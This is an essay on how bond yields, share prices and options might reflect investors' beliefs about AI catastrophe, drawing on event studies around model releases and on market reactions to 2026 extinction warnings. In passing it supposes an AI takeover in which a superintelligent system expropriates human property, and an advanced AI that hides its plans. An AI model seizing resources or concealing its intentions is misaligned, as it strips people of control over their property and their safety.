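An AI catastrophe might not kill everyone. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves points out that people who study such risks also worry about outcomes other than human extinction. Bond and share prices depend on whether property rights and the financial system survive too. People can survive the loss of their property rights, as the owners of Russian factories did after 1917, and a title to land can remain valid after the bank that holds the mortgage fails.

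The next table compares four catastrophes. Each has a 5% chance of happening before a bond pays one unit of consumption, and the bond would cost 1 if there were no danger. In the last two rows, the catastrophe halves the buyers' consumption, which quadruples their marginal utility when γ is 2.

| Catastrophe | Who collects | Share of the bond repaid | Value of one unit to the holder | Bond price |
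|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | 0 | None | 0.95 |
| AI takeover, with people alive but unable to enforce claims | No human holder | 0 | High, but the bond delivers nothing | 0.95 |
| Default or seizure, with people still in charge | Some holders, perhaps years late | 0.5 (as an example) | 4 | 1.05 |
| Deep depression, with markets open | Every bondholder | 1 | 4 | 1.15 |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a possible takeover in which a superintelligent system gathers energy, computing power and financial assets without limit to pursue its objective, even if that means expropriating everything humans own. The survivors might be desperate for food, but their bonds would not buy any. An investor who fears only this outcome will therefore pay the same for a bond as one who fears only extinction. If survivors could still trade a few things among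 themselves, such as gold or tools, those would keep some value.

When property is seized, investors can lose much more than the economy does. According to a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, an estimate based on prices will exaggerate the chance of disaster if investors lose their property to theft rather than destruction. If a government took over an AI company, for example, the shareholders could lose everything while the data centres kept running. Most people would be no poorer, so an extra unit of consumption would be worth no more to them than before.

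In a depression, a government that keeps its promises pays bondholders when they need the money most. Barro found that in the Great Depression government bills, which are short-term bonds, returned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation, while shares lost 15.3% a year. But bills lost 9% a year in the First World War and 18% a year in the Second, when they did worse than shares. Few of these governments openly defaulted, but inflation had much the same effect on lenders.

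### How much a bond must repay

The 1.15 in the table has two parts. The 95% chance that nothing happens contributes 0.95, and the 5% chance of disaster contributes 0.05 × 4, or 0.20. If the disaster is extinction, the second part disappears, leaving 0.95. For a ten-year bond, a 5% chance of the depression lowers the yield by about 1.4 percentage points, while a 5% chance of extinction raises it by about 0.5.

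If the government repays only a fraction R after the disaster, the price is

0.95 + 0.2R

This equals 1 when R is one quarter. Fear of the disaster raises the bond's price if holders expect to get back more than a quarter, and lowers it if they expect less. If a holder gets back only half, each unit is worth four times as much in the disaster as usual, so the half payment is worth twice as much as full payment in a normal year.

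More generally, if consumption falls by a fraction b, the break-even repayment is (1 − b)^γ. The probability of the disaster affects how far the price moves but not in which direction.

| Fall in consumption | Break-even, γ = 1 | Break-even, γ = 2 | Break-even, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 64% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

The falls of 29% and 64% are the average drop and the largest drop in output per person among the twentieth-century disasters that Barro used. His model assumes that when a government defaults, its bills lose the same share of their value as the economy loses of its output. After a 29% fall, bills would repay 71%. That is more than the break-even for anyone with γ above 1, so even with a default on this scale, the bill is worth more than it would be if there were no risk of disaster.

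Past defaults suggest that creditors often recover enough to break even. Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch collected more than 300 restructurings of government debt since 1815 and found that full repudiation is rare and that the median creditor recovered more than half of its claim. This is well above a break-even recovery of one quarter, though few of those creditors had seen their own consumption halve.

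### The Tsar's bonds

On 8 February 1918 the Bolshevik government repudiated the Tsar's debts. *Why Do Investors Still Hope?* (Oosterlinck 2004) reports that one of the bonds still traded in Paris the next day at 55% of its face value. Its price stayed at or above 45% until the end of 1919 and reached 62.5% that October, when anti-Bolshevik troops were fighting in the suburbs of Petrograd. Holders hoped to be paid by a new Russian government, by one of the countries breaking away from Russia, or by the French government, which had helped to sell the bonds. British holders were eventually paid after a settlement in 1986. *Settling Russia's Imperial and Baltic Debts* (Denza and Poulsen 2023) reports that successful claimants received £62.4 million on bonds and property worth £114 million. This was 55% of face value, but after seventy years of inflation it was worth only about 2% of what Russia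 had owed.

The high prices of 1918 and 1919 were therefore poor forecasts of what holders would collect. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane, 2006) attributes them mainly to extreme events that investors expected but that never happened. *One Asset, Two Prices* (Oosterlinck and Szafarz) found that the same bond traded at different prices in Paris and London, because the war prevented traders from buying in one city and selling in the other, and because French and British investors had different hopes of a bailout.

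Repudiation lowered the price even though 55% is more than twice the break-even of one quarter. That break-even applies only when the disaster halves the buyers' consumption. The revolution did not halve consumption for savers in Paris, and buyers pay extra for a bond that keeps part of its value in a disaster only if they expect the disaster to hurt them.

The Soviet Union settled because it wanted to borrow in London, and the Bank of England would not let it issue sterling bonds until it had dealt with the old ones. After a takeover, an AI system that already controlled the resources it needed would have no such reason to pay.

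### Low interest rates and fear of disaster

Fear of extinction should raise real interest rates, as Chow and colleagues argue. But fear of an AI disaster that leaves people poor while bonds still pay should lower them, so a low rate does not prove that investors feel safe.

The two fears can cancel out in the price of a bond. Suppose savers see a 15% chance of extinction within ten years, and a 5% chance of a disaster that halves their consumption while the government keeps paying. If they value a dollar four times as much after the disaster, the price of a ten-year bond is 0.80 + (0.05 × 4) = 1.00, the same as if they feared neither.

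This also weakens the upper limit that interest rates place on the probability savers assign to extinction. Assuming patient savers who expect no growth, a ten-year real yield of 2.95% seemed to limit that probability to about 25%. If they also see a 5% chance of the survivable disaster, the limit rises to about 40%.

In Barro's model, survivable disasters greatly reduce the expected return on safe assets. Barro counted 60 occasions in the twentieth century when output per person in one of 35 countries fell by at least 15%, a 1.7% chance per country per year. With γ at 4 and no disasters, the model gives bills an expected real return of 12.7% a year, compared with an actual average of less than 2% in the G7 countries. A 1.7% yearly chance of disaster reduces the expected return to 3.5%, and a 2.5% chance reduces it to −0.7%, even though the government partly defaults in 40% of disasters.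 Raising the yearly chance of disaster by 0.8 points, from 1.7% to 2.5%, therefore lowers the return by about four points, whereas adding 0.8 points of extinction hazard would raise it by 0.8 points. But the result is sensitive to γ. With γ at 3, the return with a 1.7% chance of disaster is 6.1%.

Wars provide some support for the theory. Barro estimates that the expected real return on US bills was negative for much of the Civil War and both world wars, reaching −6.8% in 1942, whereas in most economic models a burst of military spending raises real interest rates. Barro attributes the low returns to people's greater fear of further disasters during war. Ten-year TIPS yields also fell, from an average of 3.8% before the attacks of September 2001 to 2.2% in the four years after them, although the decline had begun the previous year. The wartime figures depend on estimates of the inflation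 people expected, and patriotic saving or rationing may have contributed to the low returns, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Nuclear war is a harder case for the theory. In 1988 the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott objected that if fear of disaster lowers real interest rates, rates should have been lower before the Cuban missile crisis than after it, but they were not. Barro replied that the risk of default would rise too, so the predicted effect on rates could go either way. His reply is reasonable, but it means we can't infer from interest rates how much people feared nuclear war. AI poses the same problem because nobody knows how much a government would repay after an AI disaster.

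The disaster can occur even if the economy as a whole grows. In Maresca's model, bond buyers lose wages while output soars, and yields fall slightly at every maturity even if AI spreads very quickly, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. Andrews and Farboodi also mention fear of a disaster in which assets still pay as a possible reason for bond yields to fall on AI news.

### What different assets pay after a partial collapse

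Unlike an extinction risk that is the same in good and bad futures, the risk of a partial collapse changes relative prices, because some assets survive a collapse better than others. The next table gives invented recovery rates for four assets, with the resulting prices in brackets. As before, each disaster has a 5% chance and halves survivors' consumption, and γ is 2.

| Disaster | Ordinary government bond | Gold | Land | AI company shares |
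|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, government pays its debts | 100% (1.15) | 100% (1.15) | 60% (1.07) | 20% (0.99) |
| Government inflates its debts away | 10% (0.97) | 100% (1.15) | 60% (1.07) | 40% (1.03) |
| AI takeover, survivors barter | 0% (0.95) | 50% (1.05) | 0% (0.95) | 0% (0.95) |
| Extinction | 0% (0.95) | 0% (0.95) | 0% (0.95) | 0% (0.95) |

In this example, fear of inflation makes gold 19% more expensive relative to bonds, and fear of a takeover makes it 11% more expensive. Fear of a depression doesn't change that ratio but makes bonds 16% more expensive relative to AI shares. Fear of extinction changes none of the ratios. An observer who knew the recovery rates could therefore learn something about which survivable disaster investors feared.

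Recovery rates are hard to know in advance. German shares lost 51% a year in real terms during the inflation of 1920–1922, almost as much as bills, even though shares are claims on real factories and should hold their value when money doesn't. The ratio of TIPS prices to ordinary bond prices is an imperfect measure of the fear that the US government will inflate its debts away. TIPS should do better than ordinary bonds if that happens, but the government could cancel their protection, as it did during the Great Depression with clauses that tied repayment of some American bonds to gold.

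Barro suggests that gold, diamonds and perhaps Swiss bank accounts and people's own skills would hold up better than bills in a major war. Skills would be a poor hedge against AI, which may make them worthless. Inflation can't wipe out the value of land, but the owner can't hide land or take it abroad, so its value depends on whoever controls the territory.

AI shares could be among the best or worst assets to hold in an AI disaster, depending on the kind of disaster. A depression that began with disappointing AI could bring the bankruptcies that Wachter and Wachter warn of and ruin the shareholders. If AI instead worked so well that most people lost their wages, the same shares might pay several times as much as usual, which is why Chen's households buy them as insurance. A fall in AI shares relative to bonds could therefore mean that investors have become more afraid that AI will fail,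 or less afraid that it will succeed at their expense.

An investor could also buy options that pay off only in a huge disaster. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that the prices of these options could greatly understate how likely investors think such a disaster is. If people expect property rights to collapse in any disaster that destroys 80% of all value, nobody will buy an option that pays only then.

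## How bonds and stocks have moved on AI news

Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US interest rates tended to fall in the weeks around the release of a major AI model. They looked at 30 release dates between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. The fall is puzzling because, in the simplest models, rates rise when investors come to expect either extinction or a boom they will share in.

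### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi ran an *event study*, which measures how prices change around a type of news. They chose flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these labs appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Sixteen of the 30 event dates are in 2025.

Investors can learn about the pace of AI progress from a new model, but they learn little directly about profits, as they would from an earnings report. Some people learn about a model before its release. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measured yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after it, about six weeks in all, and repeated the measurement with 30 trading days on each side.

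Over the longer window, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1%. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, and yields were still lower six weeks after it. TIPS yields also fell.

The windows overlap heavily. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on the 12th, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. A change in yields on the 17th therefore came three trading days after one release, on the day of another and one day before a third. Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to divide such changes among the releases, assuming that the effects add up and are the same for every release. They admit that this solution is imperfect.

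### Could the fall be chance?

Yields move every day for reasons unrelated to AI. If the ten-year yield typically moves by 0.06 points a day in a random direction, it will typically drift by 0.06 × √30, or about 0.33 points, over 30 trading days. Averaging 30 separate windows of that length reduces the typical random drift to 0.06 points, or to about 0.08 if the windows are twice as long. An average fall of 0.1 points is therefore noticeable but could still be luck.

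To test whether chance could explain the movement in yields, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the release dates with random dates 5,000 times, keeping the number in each year the same, and measured the change in yields around them each time. This *permutation test* gives a *p-value*, the probability of a movement at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect.

The permutation test assumes that laboratories choose their release dates independently, but one laboratory may rush out a model because a rival has just released one. Andrews and Farboodi therefore added a *time-shift test*, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test needs data from long after each release, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025, leaving 22 of the 30 dates.

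Among many bonds, at least one will probably move a lot by chance. The p-values in the next table correct for this by comparing the largest movement among all the bonds with the largest movement in each artificial history.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
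| 13 "slower" | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only the permutation test with the shorter window gives a p-value below the customary 0.05. The correction doesn't account for the choice between two windows. Andrews and Farboodi point out that doubling each test's smaller p-value does, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. The evidence that yields fall around releases in general is therefore only suggestive.

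### Faster and slower progress

The evidence is stronger for releases that made AI seem closer. Andrews and Farboodi label 17 releases "faster" because the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier during the shorter window, and 13 "slower" because it moved later. Yields fell clearly around the faster releases and showed no significant change around the slower ones. The p-values for the faster group are 0.014 and 0.06 after doubling them to account for the choice of window.

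A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ, especially with groups this small. But Andrews and Farboodi also ranked all 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. Over the shorter window, the more a release brought the forecast forward, the more yields tended to fall. The rank correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS (1 would mean identical rankings), with a corrected p-value of 0.003. Over the longer window, the correlations were weak (p = 0.441).

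The fall around faster releases also held up in several checks. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, but dropping any one release date made little difference. Dropping two or three left the direction the same, although some combinations made the result insignificant. The fall at long maturities remained significant when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the artificial dates only from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

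Around faster releases, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities. If investors had changed their beliefs only about the 2030s and beyond, the yield on a bond maturing in two years should hardly have moved. A nearer cause, such as a change in the interest rates people expect the Federal Reserve to set, would fit this pattern better.

Stocks showed no clear pattern. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved as they did around random dates, whether the release was faster or slower. This is surprising for Nvidia, because several of the laboratories use its chips. Good news about one company's model may be mixed news for a supplier, or share prices may be too volatile for an average over 30 dates to reveal a modest effect.

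### Did releases change beliefs about extinction?

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a change in the chance of a terminal state explains the whole fall in yields. They compared the price of an ordinary Treasury bond with that of a TIPS of the same maturity. The chance of survival cancels out of this comparison because both bonds pay on the same date, so if only the chance of a terminal state had changed, the two prices would have risen by the same percentage.

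At longer maturities, ordinary bonds rose more. The difference is marginally significant for bonds of nine years or more, and becomes more significant as maturity increases. The most likely explanation is that investors expected less inflation in the long run. Andrews and Farboodi write that they "strongly reject" the hypothesis that the chance of a terminal state explains everything, which seems too strong for a marginally significant result.

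Even after a decisive rejection, we would not know how much of the fall in yields reflects extinction risk. Suppose the ten-year Treasury yield falls by 0.15 points and the TIPS yield by 0.10. The ratio of the Treasury price to the TIPS price rises by about 0.5%, so something other than survival must have changed. A drop of 0.05 points in expected inflation would explain the change in the ratio. The other 0.10 points could come from a lower extinction hazard, lower expected growth, or both.

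If fear of extinction did affect yields, investors must have become less afraid, since yields fell. Andrews and Farboodi estimated the possible changes using forward rates, the rates that bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. For periods starting ten years ahead, they compared changes in TIPS forward rates around releases with changes in other windows.

In their model, greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates most for the longest periods. The shift was about equal across periods, so they concluded that uncertainty played little role. The shift of 0.098 points per release then means either that the yearly hazard fell by 0.098 points or, with γ at 2, that expected annual growth fell by half as much, 0.049 points.

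Over 30 releases, those figures add up to 2.93 points of hazard or 1.47 points of growth. Unless the hazard rose on other days, it must have started at 2.93 points or higher to fall that far, which means that investors in 2022 saw at least a 26% chance of a terminal state in each decade after the first. The growth explanation is hardly easier to believe. If people had expected the economy to grow by 2% a year, they would now expect about 0.5%, after three years of rapid progress in AI.

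Andrews and Farboodi call these magnitudes surprisingly large. A 2025 version of their paper, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, had already found falls in yields that they called economically large. The simple model therefore seems to be the wrong way to interpret this fall, even if the fall is real.

### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields even though people expect more growth. In Maresca's model, ordinary savers buy safe bonds because they expect to lose wages. This explanation only works if savers connect a new chatbot with their own future income, which was unlikely in 2022 but is less so now.

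In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, the extra demand for bonds comes from the rich. An AI boom raises the value of shares, most of which belong to wealthy households, and these households save a larger part of each extra dollar than others do. Their extra saving pushes interest rates down, which helps support high share prices and more investment in AI. This *savings glut* is compatible with a broad rise in living standards. But share prices have to rise first, and the stock market didn't rise unusually around these releases.

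Good AI news may instead make the US government safer to lend to, because faster growth would bring in more tax. Andrews and Farboodi test this directly using *credit default swaps*, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay. Swaps on US government debt should get cheaper when the government becomes safer, but the price of five-year swaps showed no clear pattern around releases, even though five-year bond yields fell. Corporate bond yields also fell. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened around faster releases, but it didn't. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, since AI could have made companies safer at the same time.

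Companies' borrowing to buy AI equipment should raise interest rates, so whatever lowered yields around AI releases must have outweighed that effect.

All the explanations have trouble with the slower releases. If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around these releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the slower releases may not have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the faster releases and 0.5 points around the slower ones. That would explain why yields didn't rise, but the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of the movement comes from a handful of releases in 2022 and 2023.

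### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that sample are closed, meaning the laboratory keeps the trained model on its own computers. Companies such as Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have released *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) studied 23 open and 24 closed models released between late 2022 and August 2025.

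Long-term Treasury yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points over the 15-day window around the median closed release, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by roughly 0.1 points around the median open release. Across all 47 models, the change was about zero. This removes much of the puzzle about the size of the earlier closed-model result. By Björkegren's account, that result implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a total of 1.5 points, when those yields averaged around 4.25%.

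The effects of open and closed releases are hard to separate because the releases come close together. DeepSeek released its open R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Google and OpenAI released closed models on 30 and 31 January. A 15-day window around any of the three contains the other two. Björkegren uses a regression similar to the one Andrews and Farboodi later adopted. He finds stronger evidence that yields move differently around open and closed releases than that they rise around open ones. In some tests the rise is hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

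If a change in the chance of extinction or limitless abundance explains both movements, investors must think that closed models make such an outcome less likely and open models make it more likely. Some people consider open models especially dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has called releasing them "just sheer catastrophe". But the release of GPT-4 seems unlikely to have reassured anyone about extinction, and bond traders seem unlikely to hold such a specific theory.

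Björkegren offers less dramatic explanations. Open models may spread the gains from AI more widely, so that bond buyers expect to share in them. They may also lead many companies to borrow to buy their own computers. Either effect would raise yields. The dates could also coincide with other news, in which case AI may have nothing to do with the pattern.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, but this difference is the strongest result in Andrews and Farboodi. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around releases that moved the forecast earlier, but the result was less statistically significant. Each study divides a few dozen overlapping events into smaller groups, so one of these patterns could easily disappear as more models come out.

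### The warnings of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, investors got more direct news about extinction than a model release provides. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios.

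US markets had already closed, so traders' first full day to respond was 9 September. On the 10th the S&P 500 fell 0.6%, its fourth loss in a row, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/10/2026* (2026), which linked the drop to a jump in oil prices during the war between the United States and Iran. Two of the four losses came before the posts. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, fell 0.68% that day and the Dow fell 0.74%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.6% as All Three Major Indexes Slip Red* (2026). If investors had suddenly become afraid of AI in particular, the Nasdaq would probably have fallen more than the Dow.

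Bond yields did rise a lot that month. The next table compares Treasury yields on 3 September (Veiga, 2026, *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease*) with those on 28 September (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump*).

| Maturity | 3 September | 28 September | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4.34% | 4.92% | +0.58 |
| Ten years | 4.77% | 5.25% | +0.48 |

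The ten-year yield was then at its highest since 2007. If fear of extinction had caused the whole rise, savers would have added nearly five percentage points to their estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years.

But there were other possible causes. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates on 16 September (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*). A week later, a surprisingly strong report on the economy made investors worry about inflation (ABC News, 2026, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 9/23/2026*). By 28 September, traders saw about a 70% chance of another increase in October.

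The two-year yield rose more than the ten-year yield, which also points to the central bank. Expectations of further rate increases routinely have this effect. Fear of extinction would have it only if people thought the next two years were the most dangerous. A constant extinction hazard would raise both yields equally, and a danger that begins some years from now would raise the ten-year yield more.

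Nvidia's shares rose on both dates in the table, by 1.8% and 1.7%, but the company had its own news each time. On 3 September it said it would buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $13 billion, and on 28 September it announced another $150 billion of share buybacks. So neither rise is evidence about what shareholders thought of Coxon and Hubinger.

### What analysts and economists worried about instead

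Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, told Peck that investors did not care about an AI apocalypse and that the question doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he was far less worried about the end of humanity than about a failure like that of CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after it sent out a faulty software update.

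Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to spend money on AI to defend themselves if it were powerful enough to threaten everyone. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported a different fear, that talk of doom might lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute other shareholders.

All these concerns are about futures in which people survive, as one would expect from professionals whose clients can collect only in those futures. They also show why AI shares could do well on frightening news. In the invented economy described earlier, one share is worth 1.53 bonds. Suppose the warnings convince investors that the chance of a boom is 40% rather than 30%, but also that a quarter of booms will kill everyone, which raises the chance of extinction from zero to 10%. The share falls from 1.30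 to 1.20 and the bond from 0.85 to 0.75, so one share is now worth 1.60 bonds.

Economists were also discussing risks other than extinction. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a column from a University of Chicago centre that polls economists, Duncan Weldon describes how investors' worries have changed. They first feared that AI wouldn't work. Early in 2026 they feared that it worked too well and would destroy software companies. By September they were worried about overpriced shares and about AI companies financing one another. The largest technology companies looked set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, and Weldon turns to a poll question about how worrying this boom is for the economy. We therefore can't infer from the answers what economists think about extinction.

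### How large a change of mind would be visible

If every investor had thought extinction impossible on 8 September and accepted a 10% chance of it within ten years on the 9th, the ten-year real yield should have risen by about one percentage point. American shares should also have fallen by about 20% if investors expected the same yearly risk to continue after the decade, based on Gormsen and Lazarus's estimate of how shares respond to heavier discounting. Moves that large would have been obvious, and their absence shows that investors did not change their beliefs en masse in this way.

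A smaller change would have been undetectable. If the warnings had persuaded investors with 5% of the money and the rest had ignored them, the yield would have risen by about 0.05 points and shares would have fallen by about 1%. The ten-year yield rose by more than that, 0.07 points, on 28 September alone. The yield typically moves 0.06 points a day, so an observer who looks at a single six-week window can't reliably detect a change below about 0.66 points, twice the typical drift over that period. A change of that size corresponds to an increase of more than six percentage points in the average saver's estimated probability of extinction within ten years.

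Andrews and Farboodi could look for an effect as small as 0.1 points because they averaged over 30 releases, but there has been only one episode like September 2026. More warnings would help only if investors learned something new from each one.

An event study also detects changes in belief, not the beliefs themselves. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given estimates of 10% or more before Hubinger did, so investors who had already accepted or dismissed those estimates had no reason to sell on 9 September. Prices could therefore have stayed calm if the market was full of sceptics, if most people had never thought about the question, or if a fair number had been worried for years.

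The second of these seems the most likely, given what Sarma said about meetings. Investors who did worry could do little about it because, as Peck remarks, existential risk is hard to hedge.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic, the company at the centre of the warnings, had no publicly traded shares in September but was preparing to sell some. Two days after the posts, *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) considered what risk factors Anthropic and OpenAI might have to list in their share offerings now that fear of extinction had become mainstream. By 29 September, The Straits Times had reported on the warning Anthropic planned to give, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October.

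The list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus takes up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the prospectus of its rival SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the list's length as 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

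The length of the prospectus's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose their risks, and shareholders may sue over a danger they left out, so lawyers have good reason to include everything. The prospectus gives no probability of extinction that investors could use to price the shares. Much of the harm it describes would happen to a business that still exists. For example, the consequences that Ortutay quotes for safety measures falling behind are safety incidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation.

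*Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at about $70 to $78 each shortly before the sale. The warning had been public for seven weeks by then, so investors had ample time to take it into account.

Even investors who took the warning seriously might have been willing to pay a price in that range. The bottom of the range is 10% below the top, and Hubinger's estimate would justify about the same discount on profits due in ten years, if the danger were the same in good futures and bad ones. An investor who fully accepted the estimate would therefore have had to lower a bid of $78 to about $70. Buyers could easily have disagreed by more than that about Anthropic's profits in 2036.

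## Trades and bets that could reveal beliefs about extinction

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people who expect AI to kill everyone should short the stock market. To *short* a share is to borrow it, sell it, and buy it back later to return it, which makes a profit if the price has fallen. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), Cowen lists ten replies he has heard from effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and probabilities to work out how to do the most good. The replies include "But I don't know when the world is going to end!" and "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" Cowen calls them "first-order wrong" because prices should fall once people recognise that doom might be coming, so a short seller doesn't have to wait for the end.

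### Shorting the market

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), a later version of the challenge, Cowen recommends put options, which give the buyer the right to sell something at a fixed price before a certain date. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a large fall, and keeping the rest of one's money in ordinary investments. The buyer can lose only the price of the put, whereas a short seller can lose any amount if prices soar.

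Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a put that lets its holder sell at 70 within a year costs 0.50.

| What happens during the year | Index | Value of the put | Time left to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 130 | 0 | – |
| Panic about AI, and everyone dies two years later | 50 | 20 | Two years |
| Panic about AI, but it is a false alarm | 50 | 20 | A lifetime |
| Sudden extinction | 110 on the last day | 0 | None |

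The put pays in both panics, whether or not the fear is justified. Someone who thinks AI is harmless but expects the public to panic therefore has at least as much reason to buy it as someone who expects to die. The trade is a bet on how afraid other investors will become while there is still time to spend the money.

Refusing to buy the put doesn't prove that someone is insincere about extinction, because even people who take the risk seriously may find it too expensive. The put returns 40 times its cost after a crash, so it breaks even if the chance of a crash is 2.5% a year. If ordinary crashes account for 1.5%, someone who sees a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and expects a panic to precede half of such catastrophes, would put the total at 2% and expect to get back 80 cents for each dollar spent. With a 4% yearly chance of extinction, the expected return would be $1.40. False alarms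 would improve both figures, and the put may be worth buying as insurance even at an expected loss.

Cowen's 2026 post responds to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. Shorting would lose a lot of money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen answers that most of the bad scenarios include moments of great worry, when the holder of a put could sell it at a profit well before everyone dies. They therefore disagree largely about how much warning there would be before an AI disaster.

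Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that people worried about AI safety mostly give optimistic investment advice. They have recommended Nvidia shares, jobs at Anthropic that pay partly in stock, and options that pay if the whole market rises steeply. Their worry starts from the claim that AI will transform the economy, so an investor who takes the opposite view thinks AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that their position is so hard to distinguish from optimism. But nobody can collect on an investment after extinction, so two people who agree about the futures in which humanity survives have good reason to own similar shares, even if one of them fears extinction much more.

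Some of Cowen's opponents say the end will come as a complete surprise because an advanced AI would hide its plans. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he replies that they are predicting that their own arguments will never persuade another investor, since otherwise markets would fall at least partly in advance. That doesn't follow, because an investor who becomes convinced that AI is both powerful and dangerous may want more AI shares. The warnings of September 2026 also reached a huge audience without any clear effect on prices. Cowen's argument works better against people who expect the public to become frightened but still say there is no way to profit from it.

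### Betting on higher interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish recommend shorting long-term government bonds rather than shares, because both fear of extinction and hope of a boom should raise interest rates. They calculate that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would reduce the value of a fund whose bonds have an average duration of 20 years by 60%. Duration measures how strongly a bond's price reacts to interest rates. Their calculation uses a rule of thumb that exaggerates large falls, and the loss would be closer to 45%. According to Chow and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has written publicly about shorting thirty-year government bonds.

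Anyone who made this bet at the end of 2022 was right that rates would rise. By March 2026, the thirty-year real rate had gone from 1.6% to 2.75%, enough to lower the price of such a fund by about a fifth. But the bet pays off whatever the reason rates rise, and nobody has shown that fear of AI caused this increase.

Yudkowsky objected to the trade in the comments under *AGI and the EMH*. Even a trader who learned today from an infallible source that everyone will be dead in 2030 couldn't profit over the next two years unless other people came to believe it too. A professional who bets on doom will die without being paid if the bet is right, and will be embarrassed and lose their job if it is wrong. With most mispriced assets, something eventually happens that everyone can see, and the trader who foresaw it collects. Some traders made fortunes from the 2008 financial crisis, for example,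 but only because the crisis happened and they lived through it. Another commenter argued more generally that markets are often wrong in ways nobody can exploit, and that "everyone dies" is a clear case.

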